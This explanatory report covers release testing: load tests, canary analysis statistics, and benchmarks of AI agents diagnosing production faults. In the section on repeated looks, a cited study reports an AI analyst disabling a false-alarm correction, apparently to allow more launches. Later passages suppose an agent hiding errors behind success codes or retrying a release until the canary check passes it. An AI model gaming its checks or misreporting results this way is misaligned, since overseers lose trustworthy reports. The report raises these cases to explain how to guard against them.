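Engineers can also make retries less dangerous. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) model a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30. After a long enough surge, the server stays overloaded even when traffic returns to normal. The failure disappears if clients wait longer after each failed attempt, which is called exponential backoff. It can also disappear if the server handles first attempts before retries, which avoids the extra delay. Limiting the number of retries doesn't remove the danger by itself, so the checkout agent's limit of two doesn't rule out this failure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that turning customers away treats only a symptom, because the cause is the order in which the system does its work.

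### What staging leaves out

Staging usually holds less data than production. A search through past orders may take a few milliseconds on 10,000 test records and several seconds on 50 million real ones. The test can also send the wrong mix of requests. In the bookshop benchmark that Schroeder and colleagues used, requests took 101 ms on average but ranged from 2 ms to 5 seconds. Requests for the bestseller list made up a tenth of the traffic and were the slowest on average. A test that left them out would greatly overestimate how many customers the database could serve.

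Caches can make staging look slower or faster than production. A newly started staging copy may look slower because its caches are empty. A test that keeps buying the same three products may look faster, because the cache soon holds every answer and few requests reach the database. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle only 300 requests a second itself but can support a load of 3,000 because a cache answers 90% of them. If a release empties that cache, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle.

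Staging may also lack other services that share a database or a payment provider with the new code, and some of those services may retry too. If the shop's web page attempts each purchase three times and the checkout service makes three payment calls per attempt, one purchase can produce nine calls.

A fault that depends on the size of the system may not show up in a smaller copy. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes an outage of more than four hours caused by a new telemetry service. The service made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the Kubernetes API servers, which manage the cluster, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. Engineers saw no problem in a staging cluster, but in the largest production clusters, thousands of machines sent these requests at once and overwhelmed the API servers.

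Before the release, OpenAI's engineers had checked processor and memory use, but not the load on the API servers. After the release, stored copies of network addresses kept other services working for up to 20 minutes, long enough for the rollout to continue. When the engineers tried to remove the faulty service, they couldn't get access because the API servers were overloaded. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024), a blog post about the outage, calls this kind of overload "an extremely common failure mode in incidents".

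### Taking the load from production

An agent with access to production telemetry can look up how much traffic to send, using the busiest minutes of the past few months for each type of request. It can also look up the size of the database, the share of requests that the cache answers, and the provider's response times and failures on its worst day. Peaks matter more than averages. If Saturday evenings bring 1,500 requests a second instead of 1,000, the provider's utilisation rises from 60% to 90%, and the average response time predicted by the formula rises from 50 ms to 200 ms.

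The agent can then enter the peak rate in an open load test. If staging has a tenth of production's servers, it should receive a tenth of the traffic, so that each server is as busy as it would be in production. This scaling works for load that depends on the number of requests, but not for load that grows with the number of machines, as it did at OpenAI.

Recorded traffic is more realistic than an invented mix because it includes rare requests and sudden bursts. The agent still has to decide whether to keep the original arrival times when replaying it, since discarding them also removes the bursts. Schroeder and colleagues tested a web server with a day of requests recorded from the 1998 football World Cup website. They kept the original arrival times in their open test but only the order of the requests in their closed test.

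A team can also copy live requests to the new version as they arrive and throw away its replies. This tests the new version with current traffic, but neither method makes staging equivalent to production. Staging still needs realistic data, and the team has to protect any personal details in the requests. Replayed requests also don't change in response to the new version, whereas real customers may reload a slow page and add to the load. Payment calls have to go to an imitation provider, because real calls would charge customers again, so the most important part of the checkout test still depends on an imitation that the agent made up.

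### Conditions that the author did not think of

An agent's load test, like its choice of metrics, is likely to share the assumptions behind its code. If the checkout agent believes that payment failures are brief and unrelated, it will write code that retries immediately and test it against a simulated provider that fails in the same way. The test will pass, and it may be otherwise well made. Production data won't necessarily correct the mistake. If the provider never failed more than 5% of calls in the past three months, a test with realistic settings will stay well below the 46% failure rate at which the overload begins.

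An agent can reduce this risk by varying the conditions far beyond those in the records, for instance by raising the provider's failure rate in steps from zero to 100%. A script can simulate hundreds of combinations of conditions overnight, but it varies only the quantities its author included. If the simulated provider has unlimited capacity, for example, varying its failure rate won't reveal problems that occur when the real provider is overloaded.

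Experienced engineers have the same difficulty. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage in which a fault in network addresses cut many services off from a database. After engineers corrected the addresses at 2:25 a.m., the system that manages Amazon's physical servers tried to reconnect to all of them at once. The work took so long that it timed out and rejoined the queue, so the system made no progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the system, and by 5:28 it had reconnected to all the servers. AWS already tested that service at large scale, but it started building tests for this kind of recovery only after the outage.

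## Comparing the new version with the old on live traffic

Live traffic includes requests and failures that nobody thought to put in a load test, so a canary can expose faults that staging missed. But even a healthy service's error rate varies by chance. An agent needs a fair comparison and enough requests to tell whether a difference in the canary's figures comes from the new code.

### A control started at the same time

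The easiest method is for the agent to compare the error rate after the release with the previous day's. Google calls this risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any metric. After a Monday release, for example, the agent would be comparing a business day with a weekend.

Suppose the shop's database has problems for an hour just after the checkout release, and 0.3% of requests fail instead of 0.1%. An agent that compares the error rate with yesterday's would see that it has tripled and roll back a good change. If the old version were also serving traffic during that hour as a control, its requests would fail just as often, and the agent could see that the new code wasn't the cause. The agent could also keep a faulty release if a quiet afternoon hides its effect.

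The control should also be the same age as the canary. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to an open-source release tool, advises against comparing the canary with servers already in production, because their caches are already full. The team should start a fresh copy of the old version at the same time as the canary, with the same number of servers and the same amount and type of traffic. For the checkout service, 1% of traffic would go to the canary, 1% to the fresh control, and 98% to the existing servers.

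Even a well-matched control shares dependencies with the canary, such as databases, networks and the payment provider. Google warns that a bad canary can harm the control, in which case both get worse and the difference between them stays small.

Another problem with testing the retry change is that a small canary adds very little load. When half of all payment calls fail, a full release would overload the provider, but a 1% canary raises the total only from 1,000 calls a second to about 1,008. If attempts fail independently, the canary loses 12.5% of its orders, compared with 50% for the control, so the new version would look far better than the old one just when a full release would be most dangerous.

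### Google's Canary Analysis Service

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google's service evaluates hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. The service runs a set of checks on at least five minutes of data from the canary (the new version) and the control (the old one). Each check compares one metric, such as the crash rate, between the two groups using a statistical test, and either passes or fails. If any check fails, the whole evaluation fails.

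The comparison is only relative, so a release can pass while both versions are failing 5% of their requests. This suits the decision about whether to roll back, because rolling back wouldn't help if the old version is just as bad. But someone still has to notice the 5% failure rate, and Google's guide to canaries recommends using absolute limits as well.

The service gives no p-value or confidence score, because each rollout tool would then need its own rule for acting on it. It also only observes production. A coding agent that queries the metrics directly reads the raw numbers, decides for itself whether, say, three extra failures matter, and may then carry out the release.

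Google's engineers don't have to choose the statistical tests, because the service learns from past releases which differences are normal for each program. But if an engineer keeps retrying a release that fails for a good reason, the service eventually treats the dangerous behaviour as normal and passes it. An agent told to get a change out could retry much faster than a person. Engineers have also ignored correct warnings and pushed broken releases, which Davidovič and Beyer attribute largely to mistrust of complex automation.

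Meta uses a similar comparison. According to *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026), its system also tracks each check's precision (the share of its alarms that point to real faults) and recall (the share of real faults it catches). A team can use both figures to decide which checks should be able to block a release.

### How many requests a verdict needs

The checkout canary serves 600 requests in its first minute. If none of them fail and an agent reports success, it could be missing an error rate five times the old one. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no failures in 600 requests is (1 − p)^600, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.5%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. It puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n after n requests without a failure.

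A minute with no errors is also common, occurring 55% of the time at the old error rate of 0.1% and still 30% of the time if the release has doubled that rate.

To detect a difference reliably, the agent needs roughly this many requests for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates of the control and the canary. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the formula gives about 23,500 requests for each version, which takes 39 minutes if each receives ten requests a second. By then, about 24 control requests and 47 canary requests should have failed.

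| Canary's true error rate (control: 0.1%) | Requests for each version | Time at 10 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7,800 | 13 minutes |
| 0.05% | 47,000 | 1.3 hours |
| 0.11% | 1.6 million | 46 hours |
| 0.15% | 78,000 | 2.2 hours |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 39 minutes |
| 0.5% | 2,900 | 5 minutes |

The figures are approximate, especially where the expected number of failures is small. Five minutes is the minimum in Google's service and the wait in Anthropic's example of an insurer's website. At the checkout canary's traffic, that is long enough to detect a fivefold rise in errors but not a doubling. A 10% rise would take almost two days to detect, so several small regressions could each pass a one-hour canary and together become serious.

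The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, in which 25 canary requests fail in an hour. Suppose the control has 36 failures in that hour. If the versions are equally reliable, each of the 61 failures is as likely to come from one as from the other. A split at least this uneven would then happen about one time in five, so it is weak evidence that the retries help. It is stronger evidence that they don't work as intended, because three attempts would leave almost no failures if timeouts were brief and unrelated.

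A larger canary gives a faster answer. With 5% of traffic each, the two versions would reach 23,500 requests in about eight minutes, exposing the same number of customers to the new version as a 1% canary would in 39 minutes. The agent could also compare a 1% canary with all the existing servers. This would cut the wait to 26 minutes, but the comparison would be less fair because those servers are older than the canary.

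Spinnaker's guide recommends at least 50 data points per metric in each run and suggests starting with three one-hour runs. At one reading a minute, 50 points take 50 minutes, which happens to be close to the 39 minutes calculated above. But the guide counts data points rather than requests, and 50 readings from a service that gets one request a minute would show very little about its error rate.

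### Why p99 latency needs more data

The p99 is noisier than the average because it depends on only the slowest few requests. In a minute of canary traffic, only about six requests are slower than the p99, so two or three that are slow by chance can change it a lot.

The simple queue model described earlier gives exponentially distributed response times. Under that model, an agent needs about 1,700 requests per version to detect a 10% rise in the average, but about 8,100 to detect the same rise in the p99. Detecting a 5% rise in the p99 takes about 31,000, more than detecting a doubled error rate. An agent usually needs even more on a real service, because one slow request holds up those behind it. Slow requests therefore come in clusters, and ten from the same cluster are weaker evidence than ten separate ones.

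An agent that watched the average instead would save time but miss some of the worst delays. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) explains why Netflix doesn't rely on averages. Netflix measures the delay between a viewer pressing play and the video starting. The longest delays matter most, because viewers on slow connections are already more likely to give up, and an extra second bothers them more than it bothers someone whose video starts at once.

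### False alarms from many metrics

A test at the 5% level flags one good release in 20. If an agent runs 20 independent tests on a good release, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Even with a dozen metrics, the most that Google recommends, the chance is 46%. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because real metrics tend to move together. For example, a slow database raises both latency and timeouts.

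The standard correction is to make each test stricter. With 20 metrics, the agent can test each at the 0.25% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. Stricter tests need more data, so detecting a doubled error rate would then take about 45,000 requests for each version, or 75 minutes instead of 39.

Using fewer metrics avoids much of this problem. Davidovič and Beyer found that a few good metrics usually work much better than all the metrics a service records, but that good ones are surprisingly rare. A good metric should be stable when the service is healthy and change drastically when it isn't.

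Spinnaker combines metrics into a score out of 100, so a single noisy metric doesn't have to stop a release. But the score can also miss a real problem, because a large group of metrics still passes if only one of them fails. Spinnaker therefore lets a team mark a metric such as the error rate as critical, so that a failure on that metric alone stops the release.

Agents make the problem worse because they can run many queries quickly. An agent that breaks the error rate down by region, browser and product will almost certainly find one group where the canary looks worse and another where it looks better. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which covers agents that update themselves, recommends setting the canary criteria before deployment. The checkout agent could do this by saving its list of metrics and limits before the first canary request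 arrives.

A team can also measure how often its checks raise false alarms. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley, 2019), an article from Google Cloud and the navigation company Waze, suggests an A-A test, which deploys the existing version as both canary and control. Any failure is then a false alarm. The article also suggests testing a version with deliberately added faults, to confirm that the checks can detect them.

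### False alarms from repeated looks

Testing a single metric many times also raises the chance of a false alarm. The 5% limit applies to one test at a sample size chosen in advance. An agent that checks the logs every few minutes and rolls back at the first significant difference risks a false alarm at each check. With ten evenly spaced checks, the overall chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%.

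Lindon and colleagues simulated the extreme case of repeated testing. They generated data for two identical versions and ran a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 for each version. Two standard tests at the 5% level raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of 100 simulations. Netflix's engineers had similarly been rerunning tests meant to be run once, hoping to catch regressions early, and the false alarms sent developers looking for faults that didn't exist.

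Checking repeatedly can also make a bad release seem good. Suppose the checkout canary fails 0.5% of its requests, five times the old rate. If each minute has a 5% chance of being error-free, there is a 64% chance of at least one error-free minute in 20. An agent that reports success after the first error-free minute will probably approve this release within 20 minutes.

There is some evidence that AI systems make such mistakes. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes simulated product experiments in which an AI developer kept revising how it analysed the data. It turned on a correction for repeated looks, but after a report showed that far fewer products were launching, it turned the correction off, apparently to allow more launches. Versions that looked at the data daily without the correction exceeded the 5% limit on false alarms. A coding agent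 told to release quickly has a similar incentive to drop the correction.

The same AI developer also wrote a rule that accounts for repeated looks at the results. It required a p-value below 0.0004 on each day from day 4 to day 13, and below 0.0414 on day 14. For a single metric, the chance of a false alarm can't exceed the sum of these eleven daily limits, 4.54%.

### Netflix's sequential test

An agent can check the results at any time if it uses a sequential test, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the agent checks. Lindon and colleagues developed one for Netflix's canaries that compares whole distributions instead of averages.

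For each version, the test plots the share of observations at or below every possible value, such as the share of videos that start within two seconds. It then draws a band around each curve to allow for chance. If the two bands separate anywhere, the versions differ, and the test can stop the canary. For n observations and a false-alarm limit α, a one-time test uses a band that extends this far above and below the curve:

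√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

The sequential test uses a formula by Howard and Ramdas, which gives a band that holds at every n simultaneously:

0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n)

With 5,000 observations and a 5% limit on false alarms, the one-time band extends about 1.9 percentage points each way and the sequential band about 3.9. The sequential band, which can be checked at any time, therefore needs roughly four times as much data for the same precision. In the simulation of two identical versions, the sequential test raised no false alarms in 100 runs.

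Netflix also needs the test to finish when nothing is wrong. The team chooses a tolerance, the largest difference it considers harmless, and the new version passes once the test rules out anything larger. The tolerance also sets a maximum length for the canary.

Lindon and colleagues report two real cases. In the first, a new version of the Netflix app made videos start more slowly, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. The median delay had risen by 11 to 255 milliseconds. In the second, a bug stopped videos from playing on multiple devices, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have taken at least 30 minutes in both cases.

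The second case is a good model for the checkout service because the test counted successes. The app sends a record whenever a video starts, so a fault that prevents playback reduces the number of records even if the broken app never logs an error. An agent could similarly count completed orders from each version to catch a fault that stops customers before they reach the payment code.

However, two successes don't show how often the test misses a fault, and the checkout canary gets far less traffic than Netflix. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the test could need about 1.3 million requests for each version, which would take the canary 37 hours. A tolerance of five points would cut that to about 87 minutes, but then a release that tripled the share of requests slower than the old p99, from 1% to 3%, would probably pass.

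For failures, a test that only counts events is more efficient. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) starts from the coin-toss comparison used above. If the canary and control receive equal traffic and are equally reliable, the next failure has a 50% chance of coming from the canary. This remains true when traffic doubles in the evening, because both versions receive the extra traffic.

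After each failure, the agent calculates how much better the data fit an uneven split than an even one. If a failures come from the canary, b from the control, and n = a + b, the simplest version of this ratio is:

2ⁿ × a! × b! / (n + 1)!

The agent stops when the ratio reaches 20. If the versions are equally reliable, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1 and its expected value stays at 1, so it has at most a one-in-20 chance of reaching 20, however long the agent watches.

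If the first eight failures all come from the canary, the ratio is 28 and the agent can roll back at once. The expected result of the 39-minute test, 47 failures against 24, gives a ratio of only about 6, so the agent has to keep watching. A single planned test of the same figures would give a p-value of about 0.01, which would be enough to decide. The sequential test therefore detects large differences quickly but needs more data to detect smaller ones. Lindon and Malek describe a streaming company that used their method to detect, in less than a second, a bug affecting about 60% of devices.

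Some faults take time to appear, such as a gradual increase in memory use that may not crash the new version for hours. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) adapts sequential testing to such delayed errors. In a real canary that split devices evenly between the old and new versions, the method detected a rise in out-of-memory errors almost immediately. But no test can detect a crash before it happens, so the team still has to run the canary long enough for delayed crashes to occur.

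An agent that runs on a schedule may not need a fully sequential test. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* explains why the company uses group sequential tests, which divide the allowed false-alarm rate among a fixed number of planned looks. Spotify advises teams to choose a method based on whether their data arrives in batches or continuously, and whether they can estimate an experiment's maximum sample size. A checkout agent that runs every 15 minutes for an hour has four planned looks. Testing at the 1.25% level each time would keep the total false-alarm rate below 5%, and a group sequential test would allow slightly looser limits. However, as Lindon and Malek point out, the agent can't extend the test if the last look is inconclusive.

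### LangChain's test on error types

Suresh's script at LangChain has no control, so it uses the previous seven days of errors as a baseline. It first removes IDs, timestamps and long numbers from each error message and keeps the first 200 characters, so that repeats of the same error are counted together. It then works out how often each type of error normally occurs in an hour.

The script uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a known average rate. It flags an error type if, at the old rate, a count as high as the one after the release or higher would have less than a 5% chance. For example, an error that happens once an hour on average has a 1.9% chance of happening four or more times in an hour, so the script would flag four occurrences. The script also flags any completely new error type that occurs repeatedly.

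Counting each type of error separately can reveal faults that don't show up in the overall error rate. If a rare error rises from one an hour to ten, the total may barely change, but the Poisson test will flag the increase. The script tests only once, at the end of the hour, which avoids the extra false alarms that come from testing repeatedly. However, this means a badly broken release stays live for the whole hour.

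The test's main weakness is its comparison with the past. Suppose an error happens 168 times a week, but only during 40 office hours. It averages one an hour over the whole week and 4.2 an hour during office hours. After a good release at 11 a.m., the test would flag this error about 60% of the time. After a release at midnight, when the error doesn't normally occur, a fault that caused it three times would pass.

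Testing many error types also produces false alarms. With 100 types that each occur about once an hour, the script would flag about two per release by chance, even if the Poisson model were exactly right. Suresh acknowledges that the model isn't exact, because an outage at another company or a surge in traffic can cause many errors at once.

The triage agent described earlier has to filter out these false alarms, and Suresh gives no figures for how often it succeeds. A control would remove many of them before they reached the agent, because an outage elsewhere would affect both versions. A small team may not have enough traffic for a control. At ten requests an hour, no control would reach a useful sample size, and reading individual errors is probably better.

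### What canaries catch

There is little public evidence on how many faults canaries stop. Waze estimated in January 2019 that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. Davidovich and Chamley don't explain how Waze reached this figure, which is almost eight years old. It also applies to a process in which a person approved the canary's result before the full release.

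The remaining three quarters aren't necessarily failures of the method, because some incidents don't start with a release. Others involve faults that no number of requests would reveal, such as a checkout that charges the wrong amount and reports success.

Davidovič and Beyer write that Google's service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and that teams which don't use it have noticeably more. But careful teams may be more likely to adopt the service, so the difference doesn't measure its effect. Google's engineers found the effect very hard to measure because nobody can know how bad a prevented outage would have been. Instead, they studied large outages that the service could have prevented but didn't, and added the features it lacked.

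### When the goal is a lower error rate

Some changes aim to improve a number that the system already records, like the startup time mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a much larger example. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that together reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API, which other programs use to access its models, by a factor of 1,000. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years.

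In this case the error count measures the goal directly, and the effect is so large that most of the statistical problems in this section hardly matter. If a class of errors fell from 36 an hour to about one a day, nobody would need a control to rule out an ordinary change in traffic. A large effect is probably also why Claude could confirm within three minutes that turning off a faulty feature flag had worked.

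Verifying that errors have fallen by the full factor of 1,000 takes much more data than verifying that they have fallen at all. By the rule of three, an agent needs three million requests without a failure to show that an error rate has dropped from 0.1% to below 0.0001%. Collecting that many requests would take three and a half days with the checkout canary, or 50 minutes with all of the service's traffic.

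An agent would also find it hard to attribute an improvement to any one fix. If 800 fixes contributed equally to a thousandfold drop in errors, each would reduce the remaining errors by less than 1%, which a canary could hardly detect. The agent would have to check each fix by reproducing the bug it addresses, and use the error rate to judge the series as a whole.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the drop. The most important question is whether the errors stopped or were just no longer counted in that class. The checkout agent could remove every timeout from the error rate by returning a success code when a payment fails. Less obviously, it could wait so long for the provider that customers leave before the request counts as failed. To rule this out, a team would need to check that completed requests rose as errors fell, and that no other class of error grew.

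## How well agents detect and diagnose faults from telemetry

A canary comparison can show that a new version fails more often than the old one, but it doesn't identify the cause or fix it. An agent that looks after its own release has to detect the fault, find the cause, fix it and confirm that the service has recovered. For example, if the agent's change makes the checkout service retry so often that it overloads the payment provider, the agent has to notice the extra timeouts, trace them to its change rather than the provider, roll the change back and check that the backlog has cleared.

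Researchers measure these skills with benchmarks, usually by breaking a small application on purpose and observing how the agent responds. Agents have done fairly well at finding the cause of a single incident but very badly at fixing many overlapping ones.

### Noticing a faulty change

SCELM, a system that judges software changes, comes closest to the check needed for a release. It gives a language model the ticket for a change and the metrics and logs from before and after it (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Interpretability in Software Change Management with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*). SCELM first turns the data into text that describes the shape of each metric, such as a single spike or a steady rise, and includes any type of log message that first appeared after the change. An earlier tool, SCWarn, only counted such messages, although their wording often reveals the cause.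 SCELM also looks up similar past changes for the model to compare with the current one.

Sun and colleagues tested SCELM on 451 changes in three industrial datasets. Its F1 scores were 1.000, 0.942 and 0.925, while SCWarn and another earlier tool scored between 0.863 and 0.909. F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 1 only if a system catches every faulty change without a false alarm. On two of the datasets, SCELM's first diagnosis was correct 77.5% and 87.9% of the time. It took about seven seconds per change.

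These are good results, but the perfect score comes from only 54 changes, so by the rule of three the true error rate could still be over 5%. The paper also barely describes how the researchers chose or labelled the changes. SCELM uses a model trained for this one task and a library of past cases, so a general coding agent might do worse.

### Diagnosing one incident at a time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested general coding agents on site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Each of its 90 problems breaks a live application, such as a shop or a hotel-booking site, while simulated customers use it. The faults range from a wrong port number to a failing disk. An agent faces one incident at a time, though some incidents combine several faults. It can read logs, metrics and traces, and run commands that change the system.

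The agent first submits a written diagnosis. Another language model grades it with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it names the component where the fault began rather than one the fault only affected. A diagnosis needs at least seven yeses to pass. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the grader agreed with a human expert 95% of the time. The agent then attempts a repair, and a program checks whether the system has recovered.

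| Agent | Model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Stratus | Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Stratus is an agent designed for operations work. Different agents had the best diagnosis rate (72.6%) and the best repair rate (78.5%), and no agent both diagnosed and repaired the fault in more than 60.7% of runs. Leading models scored below 50% on diagnosis in *ITBench-AA* (2026), a similar test from Artificial Analysis and IBM that also appeared in May. Scores have probably risen since then. Clark and colleagues note that two commercial products, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0, were released in October with newer SREGym results.

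The last column shows the results with added noise, which Clark and colleagues introduced as small unrelated disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a service that crashes and restarts. Noise lowered Claude Code's rate of correct diagnosis by ten percentage points and Codex's by almost eleven. All the agents tended to settle on the first plausible problem they found. In one case, the shop's front-end service had lost a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Claude Code nor Stratus inspected that service in any run. Claude Code blamed the tracing system, and Stratus blamed a low memory limit elsewhere.

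Agents sometimes held on to a wrong explanation even after finding evidence against it. In one problem, a service kept crashing because the database it depended on had the wrong password. The agents could see that the network connection worked and that only the database connection failed, which pointed to the login, but they often blamed a lack of memory. One run brought up the password command several times as a possible cause and still chose memory.

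SREGym also includes retry storms, the main danger of the checkout change. In one problem, the hotel-booking site abandons a call after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. At 3,000 requests a second, a brief shortage of processor time is enough to start a self-sustaining overload. In problems of this kind, agents usually found the bad setting, which is visible in traces and configuration files. But the overload also depends on a capacity limit that produces no errors, and no run identified both. The checkout agent would know about its own retries, but it could easily miss the provider's capacity, which appears nowhere in the shop's telemetry.

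Agents did worst on a failing disk. They blamed the application for handling the errors badly, and none of them suggested checking the hardware. On the 13 problems with types of failure new to SREGym, including this one, Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 28.2% of runs, compared with 60.8% on problems taken from older benchmarks. But 13 problems is a small sample, and Claude Code scored 48.7% on them with noise. Noise is unlikely to have helped, so chance probably accounts for much of the difference.

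### Right answers on weak evidence

Claude Code and Codex used surprisingly little telemetry in these tests. They mostly read each service's status and recent log messages. Only 2–3% of their tool calls queried the systems that store metrics, traces and searchable logs.

This habit is a problem because logs alone often don't contain enough evidence. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026), Cai, Nie and colleagues had experts mark the evidence an engineer should find in each of 400 failures. The evidence came from at least two of the three kinds of telemetry in 62.5% of cases, and from all three in 31%. Metrics mattered in 92.8% of cases and logs in only 56.2%.

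An agent can also name the right service for poor reasons. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 diagnoses by nine kinds of agent. The researchers traced how each fault spread between services until it triggered an alarm, then compared this path with the agent's account. Even agents that found the source often described the spread incorrectly. The paper also cites a separate benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, on which agents named a correct service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path only 61.5% of the time. If every run with a verified path also named a correct service, about a fifth of the correct answers lacked a verified path. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for faults in data pipelines, describes such answers as lucky guesses.

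A lucky guess may lead to the right rollback, but a person who has to approve the rollback can't learn much from the agent's explanation. Weak reasoning also leads to wrong answers in other runs. In the failed runs that Lu and colleagues examined, agents drifted towards unrelated services, repeated shallow queries, or didn't use decisive evidence. In one run, the agent reached the faulty service but didn't look at its metrics, then returned to the service showing symptoms and blamed that.

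These mistakes can be partly fixed. Lu and colleagues added one safeguard to ground the agent's claims in evidence and another to verify its conclusions. The share of correct diagnoses rose in every set-up they tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

### Choosing a repair that works

A correct diagnosis makes repair more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In SREGym without noise, Claude Code repaired the system in 83.6% of runs with a correct diagnosis and 54.1% of runs with a wrong one. Agents that misunderstood a failure sometimes fixed it anyway with a standard remedy for its symptoms, such as a restart. Others saw that the failure persisted and tried something else.

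In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between diagnosis and repair. They recorded 302 incidents in a demonstration shop, gave language models the logs, metrics and system events, and asked them to identify the faulty service and the type of fault and to propose a repair. The best models, which could also look up similar incidents, named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. When they carried out one model's valid plans on a live system, the system recovered in 146 of the 302 incidents.

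Many of the invalid plans tried to repair the wrong component. For example, if one service can't look up the network address of another, restarting the first service won't help, because the fault is in the address system. Even a correct diagnosis may be too brief to determine the repair. Qi and colleagues wrote a fixed rule that picked a repair from the true faulty service and fault type, and it produced a valid plan only 59.9% of the time.

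After a bad release, an agent usually has an easier choice because it can roll back, but it still has to correctly judge whether the release caused the problem. Rolling back the checkout service wouldn't help if the payment provider were down.

### Sixty faults in an hour

Production systems can have several faults at once, without the agent being given a description of each. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents under these conditions on three applications, with 11, 20 and 41 services, under continuous artificial traffic. Each run introduced about 60 faults in an hour, followed by 30 minutes with no new ones. On average, about six faults were active at a time, and each lasted between four and twelve minutes before the test system removed it.

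Tian and colleagues introduced some of the faults through ordinary-looking code changes. Each change added a feature or tidied existing code, but relied on a wrong assumption. For example, one new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects every item that costs less than a dollar. These changes passed the service's unit tests and went out through the normal release process, as a coding agent's mistake might.

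The agent starts every two minutes and works for up to 110 seconds. It receives all the alerts so far and its own saved notes, but it isn't told when a fault begins. For each fault, it earns a third of a point for linking an alert to the right incident. It earns another third if it also names the exact service and the faulty code, setting or other component, and the last third if it then repairs the fault while the fault is still active. The final score is the average over all faults, scaled to 100.

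| Method | Model | Incident identified | Cause located | Repaired while active | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |
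| Claude Code | Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 5.0% | 0% | 13.4 |
| Codex | Kimi K2.5 | 23.1% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 8.1 |

The runbook uses no language model. It groups alerts by service and looks up the response in a fixed list: roll back if errors or response times rise, restart if part of a service crashes, add copies if none is available. It beat every method except Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had found that simple rules matched or beat advanced methods on older benchmarks, which the researchers took as a sign that those benchmarks were too easy. Simple rules still do well on SRE-Marathon, which is much harder.

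Keep-agent also relies on rules. It uses a rule engine to group alerts and calls a language model once per round to name causes and propose repairs. ReAct, by contrast, is a simple agent that chooses every tool call itself. When Tian and colleagues had Keep-agent's model group the alerts as well, the score with Kimi K2.5 fell from 41.3 to 23.5. That drop is a good reason for teams that want an agent to watch their releases to let ordinary software group the alerts.

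All the methods depended on 44 fixed alert rules to notice problems. The main error-rate rule fires only when the failure rate has been above 10% for a minute. A release that doubled the checkout service's error rate from 0.1% to 0.2% wouldn't trigger it.

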